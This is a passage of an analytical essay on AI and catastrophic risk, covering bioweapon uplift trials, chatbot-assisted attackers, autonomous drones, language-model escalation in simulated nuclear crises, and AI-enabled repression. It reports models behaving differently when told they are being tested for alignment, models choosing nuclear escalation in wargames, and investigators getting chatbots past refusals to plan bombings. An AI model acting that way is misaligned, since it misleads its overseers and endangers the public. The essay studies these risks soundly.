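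Kallenborn and Ackerman agree with Bostrom that, among eight billion people, at least a handful will decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. They take some comfort in how much harder this would currently be for one person than for a group. A group needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for the end of the world. AI could weaken this protection even if it taught nobody anything new. If AI systems could do the work of a chemist, engineer or planner, a lone attacker would not have to persuade anyone to join.

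### How small chances add up

Suppose that a million people each have the means to cause a catastrophe alone, and that each has a one in 100 million chance per year of using them. Any one of these people will almost certainly never do so. But the expected number of attacks per year across the whole group is 1,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.01, so the chance of at least one attack in a given year is about 1%. Over a century, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

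Torres makes a similar calculation for accidents. If 500 people have a doomsday button and each has a 1% chance per decade of pushing it by mistake, the chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is about 99%.

The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has measured the inputs, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each of the other rows in this table changes one assumption in the million-person example.

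| Assumption | Risk over a century |
|---|---|
| As above | 63% |
| Only one attack in ten works | 10% |
| Attacks come in waves of ten, with the same average number | 10% |
| Even odds that the weapon works for nobody, or that the yearly risk is 2% | 43% |
| Better defences halve the yearly risk every decade | 18% |
| The number of people with the means doubles every decade | Almost 100% |

The two rows in the middle drop the assumption that the chances are independent. People imitate each other's crimes, so attacks may cluster. If one attack is enough to destroy the world, clustering lowers the risk, because nine attacks in each wave of ten add nothing. If a catastrophe takes hundreds of attacks, as with easy nukes, clustering raises the risk, because a wave of imitators could cause a catastrophe that scattered attackers could not. The chances may also depend on a shared fact, such as whether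 the weapon works at all. In that case, the average risk in the first year is still 1%, but half of the possible worlds are completely safe.

The last two rows matter most for the argument about AI. If defences keep halving the risk, the total risk of catastrophe never rises much above 18%, but if the means keep spreading at the same pace, it reaches about 50% within thirty years. So the starting number of dangerous people may matter less than whether access to the weapon grows faster than protection against it.

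### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

"Uplift" is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other help available. AI models do well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but these scores do not show that a beginner with a chatbot could carry out the physical laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory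 on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The people with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%). The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

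Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models often gave wrong answers on tasks that required precise genetic detail, and a novice may not know enough to spot such mistakes.

The finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that AI didn't help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Their results rule out an enormous benefit from the models tested for the people in the trial, but the benefit could still have been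 large enough to worry about.

The trial settles even less about later models. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors, that people are getting better at using AI, and that someone could connect a model to tools that automate laboratory work. They warn that strong results on knowledge tests, such as those reported in 2026 publications by OpenAI and Anthropic, may overstate how much a model helps with laboratory work. They also warn against treating their own findings as an estimate of the worst case. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training to make such weapons.

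Trained biologists are also a concern. They can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, so the same model might help them more than it helps beginners, and the trial did not include them. But the participants, unlike an attacker, did not have to find a building, buy equipment, obtain materials without arousing suspicion or combine the separate tasks into one project.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failure

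The usual reply to fears about information is that attackers seldom lack it. Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example because, information aside, it had more of nearly every resource than any other non-state group that has tried to make biological weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology.

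*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on the accounts of key insiders to reconstruct what went wrong. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult sprayed large volumes of liquid around Tokyo in the early 1990s, believing it was deadly. As far as anyone knows, the liquid harmed no one, and cult members who breathed it in stayed well.

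Secrecy hampered the cult's work on biological weapons. It chose not to order from legitimate suppliers, presumably because investigators could have traced the purchase, and Bleek thinks it probably never obtained a dangerous strain. When police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land deal in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It also lacked practical skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of the report's first edition, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He added that a trained person can make chemical weapons by following a recipe. Aum later made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

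Bleek calls the failure of the biological programme overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had got past one obstacle, several others would have stopped it. A chatbot that removed only one obstacle would therefore not have changed the outcome. But Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and he expects later groups may be less inept. An AI system might correct some of that bungling. It could tell a virologist which parts of his training do not apply to bacteria, or point out that a failed test on mice is a reason to stop and check.

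Hands-on skill may also be a less dependable barrier than it seems. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. The authorities in Japan also failed to take full advantage of the cult's mistakes. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

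### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Some people who planned violence in 2025 and 2026 asked a chatbot about it first. Judging whether AI made them more dangerous requires knowing whether they could have done the same thing with a search engine or a book.

On New Year's Day 2025, the soldier Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself moments before the blast, which injured seven people. According to TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast*, police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and where to buy fireworks. The local sheriff thought it was the first time anyone in the United States had used ChatGPT to help build a device. Officials did not disclose ChatGPT's answers, so the public cannot judge whether they improved the bomb.

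The link to destructive power is weaker still in a Massachusetts case. According to CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026), prosecutors say the teenager had asked for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family. Such stories might strengthen an intention to kill, but they do not give anyone a deadlier weapon. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, notes that Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI to plan it.

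These cases are evidence that some violent people will use a chatbot if they have one. Killings on this scale were possible long before chatbots, so the cases do not show that AI has yet put mass destruction within an individual's reach. The chatbots may also have helped investigators, who in Las Vegas and Massachusetts were able to find out what the suspects had asked.

### Defences and the size of the harm

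Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but the chatbots do not always refuse. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in planning a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. Nobody carried out the plans, so it is unknown how well they would have worked.

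Other defences do not depend on the chatbot. Bostrom suggests background checks for workers in certain laboratories. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it, and would speed up protective technology, such as systems for monitoring disease outbreaks, relative to dangerous technology. These measures would make an attack harder but not impossible, and the threat of punishment does little to stop someone prepared to die. Bostrom sees no general solution for the worst cases short of constant surveillance of everybody.

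Even an attack that got past every defence would probably leave most of humanity alive. Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which today would mean about 1.2 billion deaths and nearly seven billion survivors. He deliberately set the threshold below extinction because he thought a disaster of that size would justify drastic precautions. Applying his conclusions about devastation to extinction therefore requires further argument.

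Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood of existential harm from terrorism "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", though they accept that it is possible. Of the existing weapons that could directly threaten humanity's survival, they think biological weapons are the only ones a terrorist group could even plausibly make and use, because living things reproduce. A disease that killed everyone would have to overcome natural barriers as well as the human response, and they doubt that traditional methods could produce one. Deadlier diseases also tend to spread less easily. Genetic engineering might remove that limit, but experts disagree about how soon, if ever, small groups could use it in this way.

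They also describe two indirect routes that would take much less skill. Terrorists might sabotage a measure that protects humanity from another danger, or cause so much disruption that governments could no longer deal with such dangers. Either route could contribute to an existential catastrophe, but only if something else already threatened to cause one.

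## Autonomous weapons, war and mass killing by states

Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have, and their armed forces already use AI. This could lead to mass death in three ways. Someone could massacre civilians with swarms of cheap armed drones. AI could start or widen a war between great powers. Or a state could use machines to kill part of its own population. The three need different technologies, though people often call them all "killer robots". A drone massacre needs weapons that select their own targets, whereas a nuclear war could begin with bad advice from a chatbot and be fought with missiles that have existed for decades.

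### Slaughterbots

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. In November 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, released a short fictional film called *Slaughterbots*. In the film, a salesman presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at the person's head and sets off a small explosive charge. He says $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use similar drones to kill politicians in the US Capitol, and later students who had shared a political video.

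Russell argues that a million rifles are useless without a million people to fire them, and that a drone that needs a pilot has the same limitation. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), he and his colleagues argue that once weapons need no individual supervision, "essentially unlimited numbers can be launched by a small number of people", which makes autonomous weapons potentially weapons of mass destruction. In *why we really should ban autonomous weapons*, Walsh, Russell and Tegmark add that the killers could stay anonymous, which would weaken the threat of retaliation.

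Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, called the film good propaganda and a failed argument in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology exists. But according to Mind Matters (2018), he objected that the story also depends on the assumptions that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody will have an effective defence, that states cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He said these assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". Russell and colleagues replied that manufacturers were already mass-producing the Switchblade, an anti-personnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres.

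The war in Ukraine has since provided better evidence on most of these points. Ukraine said in 2024 that it could make four million drones a year, many of them for a few hundred dollars each, so mass production is possible. Both armies buy drones mainly to hit soldiers and vehicles, but a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian forces had also used them to hunt civilians around Kherson, killing nearly 150. Scharre was right that defences would appear. Soldiers jam radio links, hang nets over roads and shoot drones down. Attackers have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and a fully autonomous drone would need no link. Most cities also have no nets or jammers to protect them.

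In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked several air bases at once. Russia, despite its large military, failed to stop this surprise attack by cheap drones. But a state agency had spent a year and a half preparing it, and President Zelensky said that the operation used about as many operators as drones. Russell's argument implies that autonomy would eliminate those operators, but people would still have to buy, arm, hide and transport the drones, so "unlimited numbers" overstates what a small group could launch.

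As a rough estimate, suppose a drone costs $500 and half of all drones kill one person each, which is a generous assumption for the attacker. A terrorist group with $10 million could then kill 10,000 people, several times the death toll of the 11 September 2001 attacks. A state with $10 billion could kill ten million. Killing everyone on Earth would take over 16 billion drones, or about four thousand years of production at the rate Ukraine claimed in 2024. Automated factories might greatly shorten that time, but drones, unlike germs, do not multiply after release. A drone massacre could therefore be one of the worst crimes in history and still not come close to threatening humanity's survival.

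### Target lists and autonomous attacks

Reports of AI in recent wars often fail to distinguish two uses. In target recommendation, software proposes a person or building to target and a human decides whether to attack. In an autonomous attack, the weapon selects its own target. The public evidence for target recommendation is much stronger than for autonomous attacks.

In Gaza, Israeli forces have used a system called the Gospel to suggest buildings to bomb. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was male, although the army knew that about one in ten names was a mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify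 terrorists, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its analysts examine each target independently.

Either way, people approved the strikes and crews carried them out, so the attacks were not autonomous. But if the officers' account is accurate, human approval offered little protection. At 20 seconds a name, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Software that finds targets can remove most of the human labour from a killing campaign even if people still operate every weapon.

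The United States also uses such software. The Washington Post reported that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude within a targeting system called Maven to propose and rank targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. The American command said that people made the final decisions.

Most attack drones in Ukraine have a human pilot. Many now also have "terminal guidance", in which the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its drones had attacked without a human operator, and Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking without a data link, but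 it did not establish that any of them had killed someone while operating that way. Autonomous attacks on people have probably happened, but nobody has publicly documented one on the scale of the film.

### How a crisis could escalate

AI could contribute to a war between nuclear powers without controlling any nuclear weapons. For example, two such powers might have troops on either side of a disputed border when one side's patrol drone strays across. The other side's automated air defences shoot it down, and the first side's system fires back at the battery. The exchange ends before any general hears about it. Both governments then know that the enemy has fired, but not why.

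Fear of a first strike could then lead both governments into a war that neither wanted. Suppose a leader expects to lose 100 million people if the enemy strikes first, 90 million if she strikes first and the enemy retaliates, and none if both hold back. If she only wants to minimise her own side's expected deaths, she should strike only if she thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 90/100, or 90%. Now suppose AI gets so good at finding hidden missile launchers and submarines that her first strike would destroy most of the enemy's arsenal, and retaliation would kill only 30 million. The threshold falls to 30%. The enemy can do the same calculation, and it becomes more likely to attack because it has more reason to fire its missiles before it loses them.

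AI advice might make this worse. A leader with ten minutes to respond may ask an AI system to assess the warning and list her options. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn that officials may come to depend on such advice and act on it with little thought, so that the AI would in effect make the decision. If the system tends to recommend force, leaders who rely on it will be more likely to use force.

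These dangers are not inevitable. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. Better software might have caught the error. AI could also give leaders earlier warning and therefore more time, and submarines may remain very hard to find. The danger comes from faster weapons, more vulnerable arsenals and bad advice combined, and researchers have so far tested only the advice.

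### Language models in simulated crises

In the first well-known experiment, Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three situations (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack), with ten runs of each. They scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

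All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. They built up their armed forces even when nobody had attacked. GPT-3.5's average escalation score in the neutral situation more than doubled. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike, and such strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, which once explained a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

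These models are now obsolete, and their behaviour was easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral game with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, which a real commander would care about. A similar instruction could presumably make a model more aggressive.

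*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

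| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column counts three events. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 twice chose a less violent action, and a rule that simulated accidents by randomly making some actions more violent raised it to all-out war. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game without a deadline, but in games with one it escalated sharply when it faced defeat, and it won 75% of them. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession.

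Some of this violence comes from the game's rules. The side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Two games ended with a nuclear strike on the final turn that gave the attacker a knockout victory. The rules treated all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it at once. In a real crisis, launching everything would not count as winning, and concessions can save a country. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

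The largest of these studies found much more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varying the country and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but chose nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

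The two results are less contradictory than they look. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two players combined. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would contain at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and from his models responding to an opponent that had already escalated.

More worryingly, Jensen and colleagues found that the models answered inconsistently. The researchers put every question to each model five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might have been the opposite. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear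 strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

Models may also behave better because someone is testing them. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score dropped. He does not claim that the models were deceiving him, but telling a model that it is being tested for safety could make it look more peaceful than it will be in use.

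Nobody has established why models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models learn the tendency from scholarly writing, which covers how wars escalate more than how they calm down. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute and consider the cause still unknown. Until the cause is known, it is hard to predict whether a new model will have the same tendency. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model will not escalate catastrophically in military use.

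These games leave out most of what happens in a real command. The models played leaders, whereas seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A president has advisers who disagree, can telephone the enemy, and may be afraid of dying. Officers can question an order or ask for confirmation. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, though they cite an earlier game in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. None of these studies measured whether AI advice changes what human leaders decide, which is the most important thing to test. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that people should use such wargames to find faults in the models, and should not base plans or crisis decisions on the games without an auditable case that doing so is safe.

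A war between great powers is the most plausible route from military AI to an existential catastrophe. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that smoke from burning cities after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Other researchers dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Even if that estimate is right, about three billion people would survive, and the war would be existential only if they never rebuilt. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the next century. AI would raise that risk mainly by making such a war more likely.

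### When a state kills its own people

Past genocides needed many participants. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least half a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that some 200,000 people took part. A government with autonomous weapons might need only a small fraction of that number.

How much this matters depends on whether a shortage of willing killers ever held such governments back, and history suggests it seldom did. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of about 500 mostly middle-aged men, few of them fanatics. Before its first massacre of Jews in Poland, the commander offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen men accepted. More dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion went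 on to shoot at least 38,000 people.

The killing itself can also require few people. At the Treblinka death camp, about 30 Germans and about 100 guards murdered more than 800,000 people in little over a year, forcing prisoners to do much of the work. But the killers relied on far more people elsewhere. Clerks registered the victims, police rounded them up, neighbours informed on those in hiding, and railway workers ran the trains.

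AI would probably make the greatest difference to that surrounding work. Software that combines phone records, camera footage and official databases could list the members of a minority and find those who hide. Drones could then kill them where they live, without camps or trains. Some people survived earlier genocides because an official forged papers, a neighbour hid them or the killers failed to find them. An automated campaign would leave fewer such chances to survive, and it could be over before the outside world reacted. It would also involve fewer people who might refuse orders.

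No state has done this, and one that could "discard people", in Drexler's phrase, would still need a motive. A regime that used its autonomous weapons only against unarmed civilians could also still lose to a foreign army. Military defeat stopped several past genocides. The Allies ended the Holocaust, Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia ended the Khmer Rouge's killings, and a rebel army ended the genocide in Rwanda.

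A genocide that spares most of humanity would not in itself be an existential catastrophe, even if it were automated. India, the most populous country, has about 18% of the world's people, so even a state of that size that killed everyone inside its borders would leave more than six and a half billion people alive elsewhere.

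## Whether AI frees rulers from needing other people

No ruler can personally arrest a million people, read their letters or collect their taxes. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his Mamluks, the slave soldiers who enforced his rule, "like men, by their opinion". Drexler and Kaczynski both expected machines to end this dependence, and most scenarios of AI tyranny rest on the same argument. It has four premises:

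1. Rulers depend on soldiers, officials, informers and workers.
2. These people can refuse, and the chance that they will refuse restrains rulers.
3. AI can do their work.
4. The AI systems will obey.

If all four hold, a ruler with enough AI escapes a restraint that every earlier tyrant faced. He might still behave well, and a foreign army might still defeat him. The argument also applies to partial replacement, since AI that replaced half of a secret police force would leave fewer people who could refuse.

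### Whom a ruler needs

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues call the people whose support keeps a leader in office the "winning coalition". It consists of millions of voters in a democracy, but may be only a few hundred generals, party bosses and relatives in a dictatorship. A leader can buy the loyalty of a small coalition with money and privileges, but cannot afford to bribe everybody in a large one, and so has to provide things that benefit the whole country, such as roads and honest courts. On this theory, anything that shrinks the coalition makes life worse for the people outside it.

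Most threats to a dictator come from inside the ruling coalition. Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

The generals in turn need people to carry out their orders. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and foreign occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their aims 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is partly because soldiers and police are more likely to change sides when the crowd is unarmed and may include their neighbours.

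Governments also need workers, who pay taxes and can strike. Oil states provide a rough test of what happens when a government needs workers less, because oil money lets it do without much of its citizens' labour. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Even if Ross is right, the oil states are poor evidence for Drexler's fear that a state would kill people it no longer needed, because Kuwait and Qatar need little work from their citizens and spend lavishly on them. People who lose their economic leverage may lose their political voice and still live comfortably.

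### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who fired

On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The government had some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen ready in the city, and many marchers expected a massacre. But some of the militiamen had not reported for duty, and three local party officials had joined a public appeal for calm. The acting party chief in Leipzig, Helmut Hackenberg, called Berlin for instructions. When no answer came in time, he told his forces to hold back.

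In August 1991 a group of Soviet ministers and generals detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from its parliament building, where thousands of people gathered to protect him. One tank battalion went over to his side. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, later said they had refused to storm the building. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles, and the coup collapsed within three days.

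In May 1989, crowds in Beijing blocked the first troops the government sent to clear Tiananmen Square, and the troops withdrew. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city. The government arrested and replaced him, then brought in units from across the country. On the night of 3 June, the troops, including Xu's former army, shot their way to the square. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to a few thousand.

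Somebody refused in all three cities, but in Beijing too few others joined in. A model of riots that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how small a difference may decide whether refusal spreads. In a hypothetical unit of 100 soldiers, one will refuse on his own, another will refuse once one man has, another once two men have, and so on up to the last, who will refuse once 99 have. All 100 end up refusing. A second unit is identical except that the man who was waiting for one refusal waits for two. Nobody follows the first man, and the other 99 fire. An observer who interviewed both units beforehand would have found almost no difference between them.

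A ruler can make soldiers more likely to obey by punishing the first one to refuse or by using troops who have no ties to the crowd. Obedience also depends on circumstances. In 1991, soldiers declined to attack the parliament building for Yeltsin's enemies, but in October 1993 he got a reluctant army to shell it for him.

The check that refusal places on rulers was weakening before AI had much to do with it. Chenoweth calculated in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded. She mainly blamed the movements, which had become smaller and relied too heavily on street protest, but she also found that governments had learned to divide them. Refusal has saved many lives, so losing it would remove a real protection, but nobody could have counted on it beforehand, which makes it less dependable than the argument usually assumes.

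### Watching without watchers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed a great many people. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 inhabitants. The usual estimate is that it also had about 189,000 informers, which would bring the ratio to one staff member or informer for every 59 inhabitants, though the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk thinks the true number of informers was much lower.

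Language models could do much of the reading for almost nothing. Suppose every East German spoke 16,000 words a day, microphones recorded every word, and software transcribed them. A model that cost ten cents per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) could read the whole country's conversation for about $35,000 a day. That is about $13 million a year, or $140 for each Stasi officer. The microphones, transcription and storage would cost far more, but they would not depend on informers, who might change their minds.

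Somebody must still act on the results, and even a low error rate would implicate many innocent people. Suppose one East German in 10,000 was plotting against the state, and the software caught 99% of the plotters while wrongly flagging 1% of everybody else. It would flag about 1,620 plotters and 164,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a hundred would be guilty. A regime might arrest them all anyway, but people who expect punishment whether or not they conspire have less reason to stay loyal.

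Xinjiang, the Chinese region with perhaps the world's most intense automated surveillance, shows how many people such a system can still require. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that the authorities there advertised around 100,000 police and security jobs in roughly a year from 2016. The government also sent more than a million officials to stay with local, mostly Uyghur families. Cameras and databases helped the authorities choose whom to detain, but people questioned, guarded and indoctrinated the detainees. Better AI might replace some of these people, and autonomous weapons might replace some soldiers, but the authorities in Xinjiang used machines to extend repression by people, not to reduce the number of people involved.

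### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that automated monitoring reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They gathered news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. Police and other security agencies accounted for 28,023 contracts. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

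When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Going by the study's averages, roughly 18 extra incidents led to less than one extra contract. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it. Prefectures with more protests might also differ in other ways, such as wealth, so the researchers repeated the estimate using only the unrest that weather conditions helped to predict. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

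It is harder to show that the technology works, because police buy it where they already expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied the effect of weather that usually goes with unrest. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose security agencies had already built up more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Security agencies with more AI also hired fewer police afterwards, and shifted towards skilled desk workers who could use it. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence that AI replaces a ruler's enforcers, but it does not show that a ruler could do without police entirely.

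Unrest that depends on the weather probably involves many people who could easily have stayed at home. A system that deters these people might not deter a crowd like the one in Leipzig. The researchers do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. The surveillance system did not prevent the protests, but it helped the police trace participants afterwards using phone data and facial recognition. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, although a spreading epidemic and a weak economy also gave it reasons to.

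Surveillance may lead rulers to provide less for people who never protest. The political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems. He reported in 2021 that local governments with the systems arrested more activists and spent more on public security, but provided fewer public goods. Bueno de Mesquita's theory would predict this, because officials who can identify their opponents have less reason to keep everyone else content.

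### What frightened people hide

A ruler also wants to know what people think, and the more they fear him, the less they tell him. The economist Timur Kuran called this "preference falsification" and used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. On 21 December that year, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu summoned a huge crowd to Bucharest to show support for him, and it booed him on live television. The army changed sides the next day, and soldiers shot him on 25 December.

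AI trained on what frightened people say will learn from their lies. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with Chinese data on censorship and found that software was worse at recognising what censors would want to remove when its training data came from a more repressive setting. Its performance fell most during crises, when people said what they really thought, and more data of the same kind did not fix this. Data from outside the censored internet helped, so a government that censors its own citizens can improve its software with data from freer societies.

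Rulers can partly remedy this by letting people complain. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises research finding that Chinese censors have often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that might help people act together. Criticism can expose a corrupt official before anger at him spreads, but a call to gather in a square is dangerous to rulers regardless of its message.

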